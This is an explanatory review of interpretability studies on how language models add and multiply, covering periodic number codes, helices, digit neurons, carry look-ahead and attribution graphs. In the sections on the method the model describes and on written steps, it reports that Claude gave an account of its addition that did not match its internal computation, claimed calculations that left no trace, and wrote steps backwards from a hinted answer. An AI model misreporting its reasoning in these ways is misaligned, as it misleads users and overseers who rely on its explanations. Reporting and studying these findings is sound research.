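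The waves appear in the vectors that a pretrained model assigns to its number tokens. GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers, reached 53.95 per cent accuracy when trained on the same exercises from random starting weights. It reached 100 per cent in all five runs when it started with pretrained token vectors, which were held fixed, and random weights everywhere else. Pretrained vectors therefore make exact addition easier to learn. But they contain more than waves, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that the waves caused the improvement.

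In *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers and Mikhail Belkin later warned against reading too much into such patterns. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model they examined, whether or not it was a transformer. They also found these peaks in simple word vectors that predate large language models, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model.

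A peak at period 10 means only that the average vector for numbers ending in 8 differs from the average for other endings, not that the network can separate the groups. Fu and colleagues prove this with a made-up code that gives each number the value *Ar* + *Bm*, where *r* is the last digit and *m* is the number formed by the digits before it. With *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.01, the value of 168 is 8.16 and that of 171 is 1.17, so the last digit is easy to read. With *B* = 7, both numbers have the value 120, and no method can recover their last digits. The group averages still differ by exactly as much as before, and the peak at period 10 is just as high.

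Real networks show the same gap. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million weights on the same text. A linear probe could read the last digit from the transformer's number vectors about 87 per cent of the time. The probe did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, even though the LSTM's peak at period 10 was higher than the transformer's.

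The researchers altered the training text to find out what the transformer had learned from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, the peaks remained but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. When they moved whole sequences of numbers into unrelated passages, the probe's accuracy on last digits dropped to about 36 per cent. So the peaks reflect how common each number is, while a usable code depends on which words and numbers occur together.

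Addition exercises can also produce a usable code, but only under some conditions. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on numbers of up to nine digits, with three digits per token. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, plus a possible carry, so the task contains modular addition. These networks reliably learned periods 2, 5 and 10. When each number fit in a single token, the networks learned different codes from run to run, none with readable remainders. GPT-2-XL likewise failed to develop waves from the exercises alone. The base also matters, since training in base 15 produced readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 but training in base 16 produced none.

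This criticism applies to any argument that infers a model's method from a peak alone. It is weaker against the filtering experiments, in which removing the waves changed the model's answers as predicted.

The number vectors of most recent models hold usable periodic codes. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested three families of models with 1 to 72 billion weights, using a probe designed to read wave patterns. For nearly all the models, the probe identified numbers it had not seen in training almost perfectly. Its accuracy fell to zero when they shuffled the number vectors, so it wasn't flexible enough to fit any set of vectors.

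In the Llama 3 model with one billion weights, the probe misread the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting their vectors to fit the common pattern cut the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent. This is a small test, but it suggests that the model does use the pattern.

The exception is OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its input vectors for numbers show little of the wave pattern, yet it gets only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong. It may build waves in its first layers or add without them.

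### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) concluded that models represent numbers on circles by studying their mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers at once, most of its wrong answers differed from the correct sum by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, and often it wasn't the last. If a model stored numbers as points on a line, noise would usually push an answer to a neighbouring number instead.

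The model's comparisons also suggest that it doesn't represent numbers as points on a line. It correctly picked the larger of two numbers 94 per cent of the time when they differed only in the units, 97 per cent when only in the tens and 92 per cent when only in the hundreds. If it placed numbers on a line, it should find 121 and 122 much harder to tell apart than 121 and 921.

Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit. Each probe maps the model's vector to a point on a circle with ten evenly spaced positions, one for each digit value, so for 375 the three probes should give angles of 108, 252 and 180 degrees. On numbers not used in training, the probes got every digit right 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. Probes for other bases rarely exceeded 20 per cent accuracy, though base 5 did better than most.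 A single probe using a circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

Levy and Geva then tested whether changing a digit's circular code changes the model's output. In the prompt "375 + 0 =", moving the code for the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle should change the 7 to a 2, so that the model prints 325. Across all numbers from 0 to 999, the edit produced exactly the intended change in 10 per cent of cases for the tens and 15 per cent for the units and the hundreds. About half of the outputs came close, for example with the new digit off by one. Picking a replacement number at random would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, so the circular codes do affect the output, but they clearly aren't all that the model uses. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold several redundant codes, or that some information had already moved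 to other positions before they intervened.

Digit dials and waves are hard to tell apart, because a probe trained to detect one would largely detect the other. The units dial is a wave with period 10. The tens dial moves in jumps, so it stays at 252 degrees from 370 to 379, while a wave with period 100 moves smoothly from 252 to 284.4 degrees over the same range.

### The generalized helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined waves and size in one formula for representing a number, and tested whether models use it to add. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, compared with the 23 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues measured, but Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller sums and a prompt that included an instruction to output only a number.

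A helix has the shape of a spring: a point goes round a circle while it moves along a line. The generalized helix has one line and several circles. For a number *a*, Kantamneni and Tegmark model the vector at its token as

$$\text{helix}(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

with the periods *T* equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. The nine quantities in the bracket depend only on the number. The matrix *C*, which they fit to the model, specifies the direction in which the network stores each quantity. (The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of them do any work.)

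To add two numbers, a network could add their positions on the line and their angles on each circle:

| | 15 | 93 | 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 15 | 93 | 108 |
| Period 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° |
| Period 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° |
| Period 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° |
| Period 100 | 54° | 334.8° | 28.8° |

All four circles put 108 exactly where they put 8, because each period divides 100. Only the line separates the two.

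A model could in principle add using only a line of number positions, but the positions would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors that explained 99.7 per cent of the variance along it. They then added positions on that line and chose the number nearest the result. For answers up to 100, this method was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Circles with short periods tolerate more noise because neighbouring numbers are far apart on them.

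The researchers used activation patching to test whether the network relies on the helix. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, such as 40 + 93, replaced the vector for 40 with a substitute for 15 and measured how much the logit of 108 rose. The real vector for 15 is the best possible substitute. On average over 100 pairs of prompts, at the layer where each substitute worked best, the logits rose as follows:

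| Substitute for the vector | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The real vector | 8.34 |
| Generalized helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Principal components are the directions along which the vectors vary most. The helix restored more than nine principal components did, even though the components keep part of the real vector and the helix is calculated only from the number 15. Circles alone did nearly as well, which makes sense for inputs below 100, since the circle with period 100 gives each input its own position.

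Three further checks supported the helix. It still beat the principal components when the researchers fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers and tested it on the rest. It failed when they fitted it to numbers in a shuffled order. Removing the helix directions from the vector did about as much harm as removing the whole vector.

The helix had mixed results on tasks other than addition. It did better than the principal components at subtracting 23 and at telling odd numbers from even ones. It did worse on whole-number division by 5 (4.55 against 5.24), multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65) and solving *x* − *a* = 0 (4.56 against 4.77). Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number vectors probably have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

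### Four steps in GPT-J

They propose that GPT-J adds by a form of the Clock algorithm, in four steps:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices, each at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for *a* + *b*.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

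For the second step, they patched attention heads and found that patching just 20 of the 448 restores 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of these 20 mainly carry the input helices to the last position. Five others, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, write the helix of the sum directly to the logits, and the remaining four do some of both.

The MLP layers have more influence than attention in GPT-J, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned model, where attention did most of the remainder computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark separated each MLP layer's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later layers. Layers 14 to 18 act mostly through later layers, and the helix for *a* + *b* fits their output increasingly well. From layer 19 onwards, the fit gets worse and the direct effect grows, as expected if these layers are translating the helix into an answer.

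Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, are enough for it to complete 80 per cent of the prompts when the rest are fixed at their averages. The total input to each of these neurons rises and falls periodically with *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, most often with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real inputs with fitted sums of lines and waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance. The fitted formulas depend mostly on *a* and *b* separately in layers 14 to 18, and on *a* + *b* in later layers.

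This account also helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. The answers that were 10 too low do not seem to come from missed carries, because the researchers found no significant sign that the last digits of *a* and *b* added up to 10 or more especially often in those cases. They found a strong wave with period 10 in the final logits, which also supports the answers 10 above and 10 below the right one. A slight general bias towards smaller numbers would explain why the wrong answers are too low more often than too high.

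### The missing multiplication

The evidence is weakest for the third step, where the Clock algorithm multiplies waves in *a* by waves in *b*. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that GPT-J has a helix for each of the two inputs and one for the output. They suspect that it does this multiplication, but they couldn't isolate it anywhere in the model.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" treats the helix for *a* + *b* as compelling evidence that all three models it studies use the Clock algorithm, which seems too strong. If a model normally represents numbers as helices, it would presumably represent 108 as a helix however it had worked out the sum. The helix shows the format of the answer but leaves open how the MLP layers compute it. The paper acknowledges that a model may use the Clock alongside other methods. It also reports that the helix for *a* + *b* had less causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B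 than in the other two models, and says this model likely uses a modified algorithm.

They suggest that the difference lies in Llama's gated MLP layers. A gated neuron measures its input in two ways and multiplies the results:

$$a_i(x)=\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$$

Here *g* and *u* are two input vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If the input along *g* varies as a wave in one number and the input along *u* varies as a wave in the other, the neuron computes the kind of product used in the Clock algorithm.

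Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that do something like this. They asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six steps round a circle of months, although earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in one. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it print 14, or sometimes 114, which has the same position as 14 on any circle whose period divides 100.

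Much of the addition takes place in one MLP layer, at position 18, and depends on 28 of its neurons, about 0.2 per cent. Setting those neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums of numbers up to 100 from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting every other neuron in the layer to zero cut it only to 86. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's output acts like an arrow on the dial for its period, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points to the sum. For four hours after 18:00, the arrows with period 10 together point to 2, the last digit of 22.

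In questions about months, weekdays and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons use a separate input vector for each number. One neuron with period 5 has a gate that opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its other input responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. The neuron multiplies the two, combining the numbers in a way that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not observe in GPT-J, which has no gates.

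In ordinary addition, however, all 28 neurons respond to both numbers through both vectors, so the multiplication is much harder to see. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two numbers may be partly merged before they reach this layer. To steer the model towards a different sum by resetting its waves, they had to make the waves ten times their normal size, which they take as a sign that waves alone may not override everything else the model computes. They also studied only one model, and GPT-J, whose neurons are ungated, must combine the two numbers in some other way.

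## Separate pathways for last digit, size and carry, and the effect of written steps

Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to split an addition into parts and work on them at the same time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how the model completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in one forward pass. One pathway estimates the size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and together they give 95.

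### Tracing 36 + 59

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. Its 30 million units are called features. Only a few are active on any prompt, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 9. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how strongly they influenced each other and the output.

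In the graph for 36 + 59, the size pathway starts with rough features, such as one for adding something near 57. These feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The last-digit pathway starts with exact features for the last digits. These feed a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. That feature then activates one for sums that end in 5.

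The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the size estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum. No separate carry is needed, because the estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. Zhou and colleagues found a similar division between size and remainders in GPT-2-XL, and the range and modulo neurons in Llama-3-8B could support such a division too.

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table feature, because it links one pair of final digits to one result. A network has a good reason to use features like this. Suppose a feature fires when its total input is above zero, and that this total, *f*, is a number that depends on the first digit plus a number that depends on the second. Then

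$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

because both sides add up the same four numbers. A feature that fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3 must therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't pick out exactly the pairs that make 5. The network can get around this by first detecting individual pairs and then combining the pairs that have the same result.

The graph describes the imitation network, so Anthropic's researchers tested the graph's predictions on the model itself. They reversed the activity of the features for a final 6, which shut down the last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the units and kept the tens digit. But reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. When they reversed the features for the rough size of the two numbers, the size pathway failed and the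 last-digit pathway kept working. These results are good evidence that the two pathways are largely separate, but they don't show exactly what each one does when the other is damaged.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

The imitation network doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, and the graph records the difference as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The graph also treats the original model's attention patterns as given, so it shows what information attention moved but not why. In another example that Lindsey and colleagues examined, where the model gives the opposite of "small" in French, the graph is missing an important step that seems to work by changing where attention heads attend.

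The researchers then remove nodes and connections that have little influence and group the remaining features by hand. They say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples come from these successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

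The graph for 36 + 59 can show that the model uses a size pathway and a last-digit pathway, particularly since the intervention results match it. But the model may also compute a carry in the part of its computation that the graph misses.

### The same digit features in other texts

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit addition problem. One is a table of astronomical measurements, in which a period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicts that this one will end at minute 45. Another is a table of business costs that rise by roughly $9,000 a row, where the feature is active as the cost goes from $26,880 to $35,820.

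The feature also responds to academic citations. The journal *Polymer* was founded in 1960, so the model can work out the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. In the graph for this citation, Lindsey and colleagues recognised five features from ordinary sums and found others for the journal's founding year. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

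The model can also use a sum without printing it. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards printing 9, but other features indicate that the expression contains a multiplication, so the model uses 9 as an intermediate result.

This reuse makes it unlikely that the model recalls the text "36+59=95" from its training data. In each case, the model must first work out that it should add and which numbers to add. This is a large part of the task, and Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model does it.

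### The method the model describes

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as in the shorter prompt.

| | Method the model described | Method in the graph |
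|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | A feature for 6 and 9 activates one for sums ending in 5 |
| Tens digit | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | A rough estimate puts the sum near 92 |
| Carry | The 1 moves from the units to the tens | No separate carry |
| Order | Units first, then tens | Both pathways at once |

The two methods find the last digit in the same way, since a pupil also remembers what 6 + 9 makes, but they find the tens digit differently.

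Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it developed its own method of adding during training, without following any such explanation. This account is plausible, but the researchers report only one conversation, and the model's stated method would be partly right if the model computes a carry that the graph misses.

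### Separate groups of neurons for each digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph separates the last digit from the size of the whole number. *Modular Arithmetic* describes a finer division, with one neuron group each for the units, tens and hundreds. In the study's main example, Llama-3-8B computes 347 + 231 = 578. When the researchers replaced the activity of its units group with the activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer became 573, which combines the old hundreds and tens with the new units.

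The intervention didn't always work this cleanly. In 200 pairs of additions, it changed the answer to exactly the intended number 51 per cent of the time for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In the larger Llama-3-70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. These are best cases, because the researchers tried several thresholds for including neurons in a group and reported the most effective one.

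On average, the groups included about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer studied, while Nikankin and colleagues kept only 1.5 per cent for their circuits. Replacing the activity of so many neurons could easily disturb the whole answer, so it is informative that the other two digits usually stayed close to their original values. Such large groups are also a much less precise description than a list of heuristics. Among the neurons most sensitive to each digit, the researchers found some familiar heuristics, such as one for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group.

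None of the sums in the main experiment had a carry. To test whether the units group passes a carry to the tens, the researchers took its activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and inserted it into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 582 if the group passes on the carry and 572 if it doesn't. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. A similar test with the tens group gave 528, the answer without a carry, more often than 628.

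The carry into the tens digit therefore doesn't seem to come from the neurons that produce the units digit. The experiment doesn't show where the carry does come from. It could come from a rough estimate of the whole sum, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but nobody has shown that Llama-3-8B works this way.

The study also covers Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that writes one digit at a time. When it is about to write the hundreds digit, it has a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that shrinks in later layers, and none for the units. This would be enough to detect a carry that starts in the tens column, but not one that starts in the units.

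### How far ahead a model can foresee a carry

People add in columns from right to left because carries move in that direction. A model that writes its answer from left to right must know about a carry before writing any of the digits that produce it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that language models look only one column ahead.

Let *t* be the sum of the digits in a column, and number the columns from 0 for the units. The true carry into column *i* can depend on every column to its right. The proposed heuristic uses only the next one:

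$$c_i \in \left\{\left\lfloor\frac{t_{i-1}}{10}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor\frac{t_{i-1}+c_{\max}}{10}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and *c*ₘₐₓ is the largest carry that could enter that next column (1 when adding two numbers). If the two values are the same, the carry is certain; otherwise the heuristic picks one of them at random.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry of 1 whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. The heuristic doesn't use the units, so it picks 3 or 4 at random as the first digit of the answer, which should be 402.

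The problem gets worse when a carry runs through several columns, as in 4,999 + 1:

| Column | Sum of its digits | Sum in the next column | Carry according to the heuristic | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 4 | 9 | 0 or 1 | 4 or 5 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 0 or 1 | 9 or 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | 0 | 0 |

The possible answers are 4,900, 4,000, 5,900 and 5,000. If the two guesses are independent, the heuristic gets the sum right one time in four. A model would have to look three columns ahead to write the 5 with certainty.

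Combining a size estimate with a last digit would also be harder for numbers like these. The estimate still has to be less than 5 away from the true sum, which requires much greater relative precision for a sum of 5,000 than for sums up to 100.

Baeumel and colleagues tested the heuristic on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both write one digit at a time. They compared five kinds of three-digit sum, with 100 examples of each. The models had trouble with the first digit when the tens digits added up to 9, whether the units produced a carry, as in 246 + 155 = 401, or not, as in 256 + 142 = 398. If carries alone caused the errors, the models should have done well on the second kind.

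Results from linear probes support the same conclusion. When the models were about to write the first digit, a probe could recover the last digit of the answer from their internal state less than 24 per cent of the time. It recovered the middle digit notably more often.

Llama-3-8B writes three digits per token, so it has to work out all three at once, but it still seems to look only one digit beyond the token for a carry. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the first token should be 223. Its last digit depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds, and the model's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in sums like this. It did well when the carry started in the hundreds column, as in 111,721 + 111,435.

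The models' overall accuracy fits the heuristic less well than it seems to. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time, because only one of the 19 possible sums of two digits, 9, forces it to guess. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemma reached 98.0 per cent and Mistral 97.5. But the 19 sums aren't equally common. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so the heuristic has to guess in about 10 per cent of cases and should be right about 95 per cent of the time. The models apparently also use some information from digits further to the right. The kinds of addition problem they get wrong are therefore better evidence for a short look-ahead than their average accuracy.

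Adding more numbers increases the uncertainty, because larger carries become possible. For 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28 and the carry from the units can be anything from 0 to 3. The carry into the hundreds is therefore 2 or 3, so the first digit of the answer (901) could be 8 or 9. With four numbers, the heuristic leaves the carry uncertain whenever the sum of the next column ends in 7, 8 or 9, three times as often as with two numbers. When Baeumel and colleagues added more numbers, the accuracy of Mistral and Gemma on the first digit fell roughly as predicted, and with eight to eleven numbers it fell even further. They didn't test whether larger models look further ahead.

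With three or more numbers, a model can fail for reasons other than the carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, studied GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022. It did well on sums of two numbers but solved at most 12 per cent of problems such as 75 + 16 − 48. In 62 per cent of these problems, the logit lens showed attention bringing at most one of the three numbers to the last position. This is only suggestive, because the lens often showed just one number in two-number problems too, and the model usually solved those.

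Timing may also matter. When GPT-NeoX-20B added two larger numbers, the right answer began to appear only around layers 35 to 40 of 44. If a second operation depends on the first result, the model has very few layers left to do it.

### What written steps change

When a model writes out its working, it runs another forward pass for every token and can use what it has already written. For 4,999 + 1, it could start with the units and write that 9 + 1 makes 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. To get the tens digit, it then adds 9, 0 and the 1 it has just written. It repeats this for the hundreds and thousands. The model doesn't have to work out any carry in advance, because each one is already in the text when it is needed. Adding longer numbers this way takes more passes without making any single pass harder.

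The effect of written steps depends on how they divide the problem. A model could add 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 by writing the running totals 447, 645 and 901, so that each step adds only two numbers. But in the last step, 645 + 256, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry from the units passes through to the hundreds. A model that writes this total from left to right still has to account for the units, two columns ahead, before it writes the first digit. Starting with the units removes that difficulty.

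The steps also have to come before the answer to affect it. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about carrying the 1 after it had printed 95, so those words couldn't have helped it find the answer. If it had written them first, later forward passes could have used the carry, and its description might have become true.

Even steps written before the answer don't necessarily contribute to it. Anthropic reports that when a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude had features for the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64, which matched its written working. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to write steps that would lead to that answer. Written working makes a longer calculation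 possible, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model carried it out.

### Multiplication with and without written steps

Multiplication puts much more pressure on a single pass than addition, because most digits of the answer depend on many pairs of digits. If *a* and *b* are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, digit *k* of the product is

$$c_k=(s_k+r_{k-1})\bmod 10,\qquad s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j,\qquad r_k=\left\lfloor\frac{s_k+r_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor$$

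Here *s* is the sum of the digit products in a column and *r* is the carry. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands digit of the answer depends on four digit products in its own column and on a carry from six other products.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on this task. They wrote all numbers with the units digit first, so the models could produce the digits in the same order as the carries. After ordinary training on questions and answers, a two-layer model and a 12-layer model were still less than 1 per cent accurate.

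Another two-layer model reached 100 per cent. At first, its training examples included written steps. For 12 × 34, these would be 48 for 12 × 4, 360 for 12 × 30 and the running total of 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed more of the steps, starting from the left, until only the question and the answer remained. The model needed the written steps to learn multiplication but could multiply without them once trained.

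The researchers found traces of those steps inside the model. In the first layer, attention heads attend to pairs of digits that have to be multiplied and store information about them at earlier positions in the text. In the second layer, heads retrieve the pairs needed for the next digit of the answer. Each head stores a weighted sum of two digit vectors, which identifies the pair but isn't their product, so the MLP layers presumably do the multiplying. The model represents digits with waves of periods 10, 5 and 2. In three dimensions, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another, parallel to it. The model that failed had no obvious pattern of this kind.

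The failed model learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost immediately, and the third-lowest later, but it never learned the four in between. Bai and colleagues then gave a model the extra training task of predicting the running total for each column from its internal state. With this help, it learned to multiply without seeing written steps. The transformer was evidently capable of the computation, but ordinary training had failed to find it. Bai and colleagues say that a larger model doesn't solve the problem, but they cite earlier work in which ordinary training of a model with two billion weights reached 95 per cent. Size may therefore help more than their comparison suggests.

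In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that these distant connections between digits come from how we present the problem rather than from multiplication itself. He places the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid, where each step of the calculation involves only neighbouring cells. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the column totals from the units upwards are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. The 2 becomes 0 and sends a carry of 1 to the next column, which then also holds 2, and so on until the result is 100011, or 35.

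A network with 321 weights learned this local rule from numbers with two to six binary digits. When applied repeatedly, it gave the right answer in every test, including 50 pairs of numbers with 4,096 binary digits each. A transformer trained on the same grid predicted single steps perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on larger grids.

The grid already contains every digit product, and the researcher supplied the correct next state for each training example, so the network only had to learn how to move the products into columns and carry. This makes its success less surprising, since it didn't discover long multiplication for itself. The experiment still shows that a very simple rule is enough once a system has a suitable layout and can take more steps for longer numbers. According to Wei, written working supplies the extra steps but keeps the text in a single line, so it solves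 only part of the problem.

### Do models need a different design?

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues suggested that improving models' mathematics may require fundamental changes to how they are trained and designed. For answers without written working, later evidence supports the need for new training more clearly than the need for new designs. Bai and colleagues succeeded by changing only the training, but their model handles only numbers of a fixed length. The model that worked for much longer numbers had a different design.

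Writing out the steps can get around the problem without changing the transformer or its heuristics. A model could add numbers with hundreds of digits this way if it made very few mistakes in the individual steps.

Success at mathematics in 2026 therefore doesn't by itself refute the claim that a single pass relies on heuristics. If ordinary transformers succeeded by writing out their working, that would be evidence against the need for a new design. The evidence would be weaker if the model had used a calculator or another program, as Bai and colleagues suspect some commercial models do when they multiply long numbers.

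These studies looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, open models from 2024 or earlier, and small networks trained on one task. In almost all of the experiments, the model answered in one pass, or one pass per token, without writing out any working first. The failures they found therefore do not set a limit on what current models can do.

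## Whether the two accounts describe one computation

Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark found number helices in the same two models and concluded that both models add with the Clock algorithm. The two studies also used closely related Llama models, Llama-3-8B in the first and Llama-3.1-8B in the second. Both accounts rest partly on interventions, so if they were incompatible, at least one would have to be wrong about GPT-J.

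Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier account "only a partial view", because many other features also contribute to the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark say the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble". The two studies also used different sums. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300, while Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99. In GPT-J, the vectors for numbers shift sharply at 100 along the main direction in which they vary, which Kantamneni and Tegmark take as a sign that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of sums.

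### Translating remainder rules into waves

Much of the apparent conflict is a difference in notation. Take the rule "*n* leaves remainder *r* when divided by 10", and let it equal 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't. Then

$$[\,n \text{ leaves remainder } r\,]=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi k(n-r)}{10}$$

The term with *k* = 0 is a constant. The terms for *k* and 10 − *k* are the same wave, so the other nine terms amount to five waves, with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. For the rule "the result ends in 8", they add up like this:

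| Wave | Ends in 8 | Ends in 9 | Ends in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 10 | 2 | 1.618 | −2 |
| Period 5 | 2 | 0.618 | 2 |
| Period 10/3 | 2 | −0.618 | −2 |
| Period 2.5 | 2 | −1.618 | 2 |
| Period 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Waves can also be translated into rules. A wave with period 10 that peaks at 0 is a weighted sum of ten last-digit rules. The rule for 0 has a weight of 1, the rules for 1 and 9 have a weight of 0.809, those for 2 and 8 have a weight of 0.309, and so on down to −1 for 5. Anything that depends only on the last digit can be described equally accurately as a set of rules or a set of waves.

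Range rules correspond mainly to waves with long periods. If a rule equals 1 from 150 to 180 and 0 for every other number up to 999, waves with periods longer than 31 account for about 90 per cent of its variation, and waves with periods below 10 account for about 3 per cent. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that long and short waves serve different functions in GPT-2-XL.

The measured periods only partly match the translation. Zhou and colleagues found short periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A rule for the last digit should also produce a wave with period 10/3, as strong as the one with period 10, but they don't list one. Rules for remainders after division by 2 or 5 can't explain the difference, because they add nothing at period 10 or 10/3. This suggests that the neurons respond smoothly to the last digit instead of singling out one value. The evidence is limited because it comes from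 a fine-tuned model. Feucht and colleagues tested only whole-number periods in Llama-3.1-8B, so they could not have found 10/3 or 2.5.

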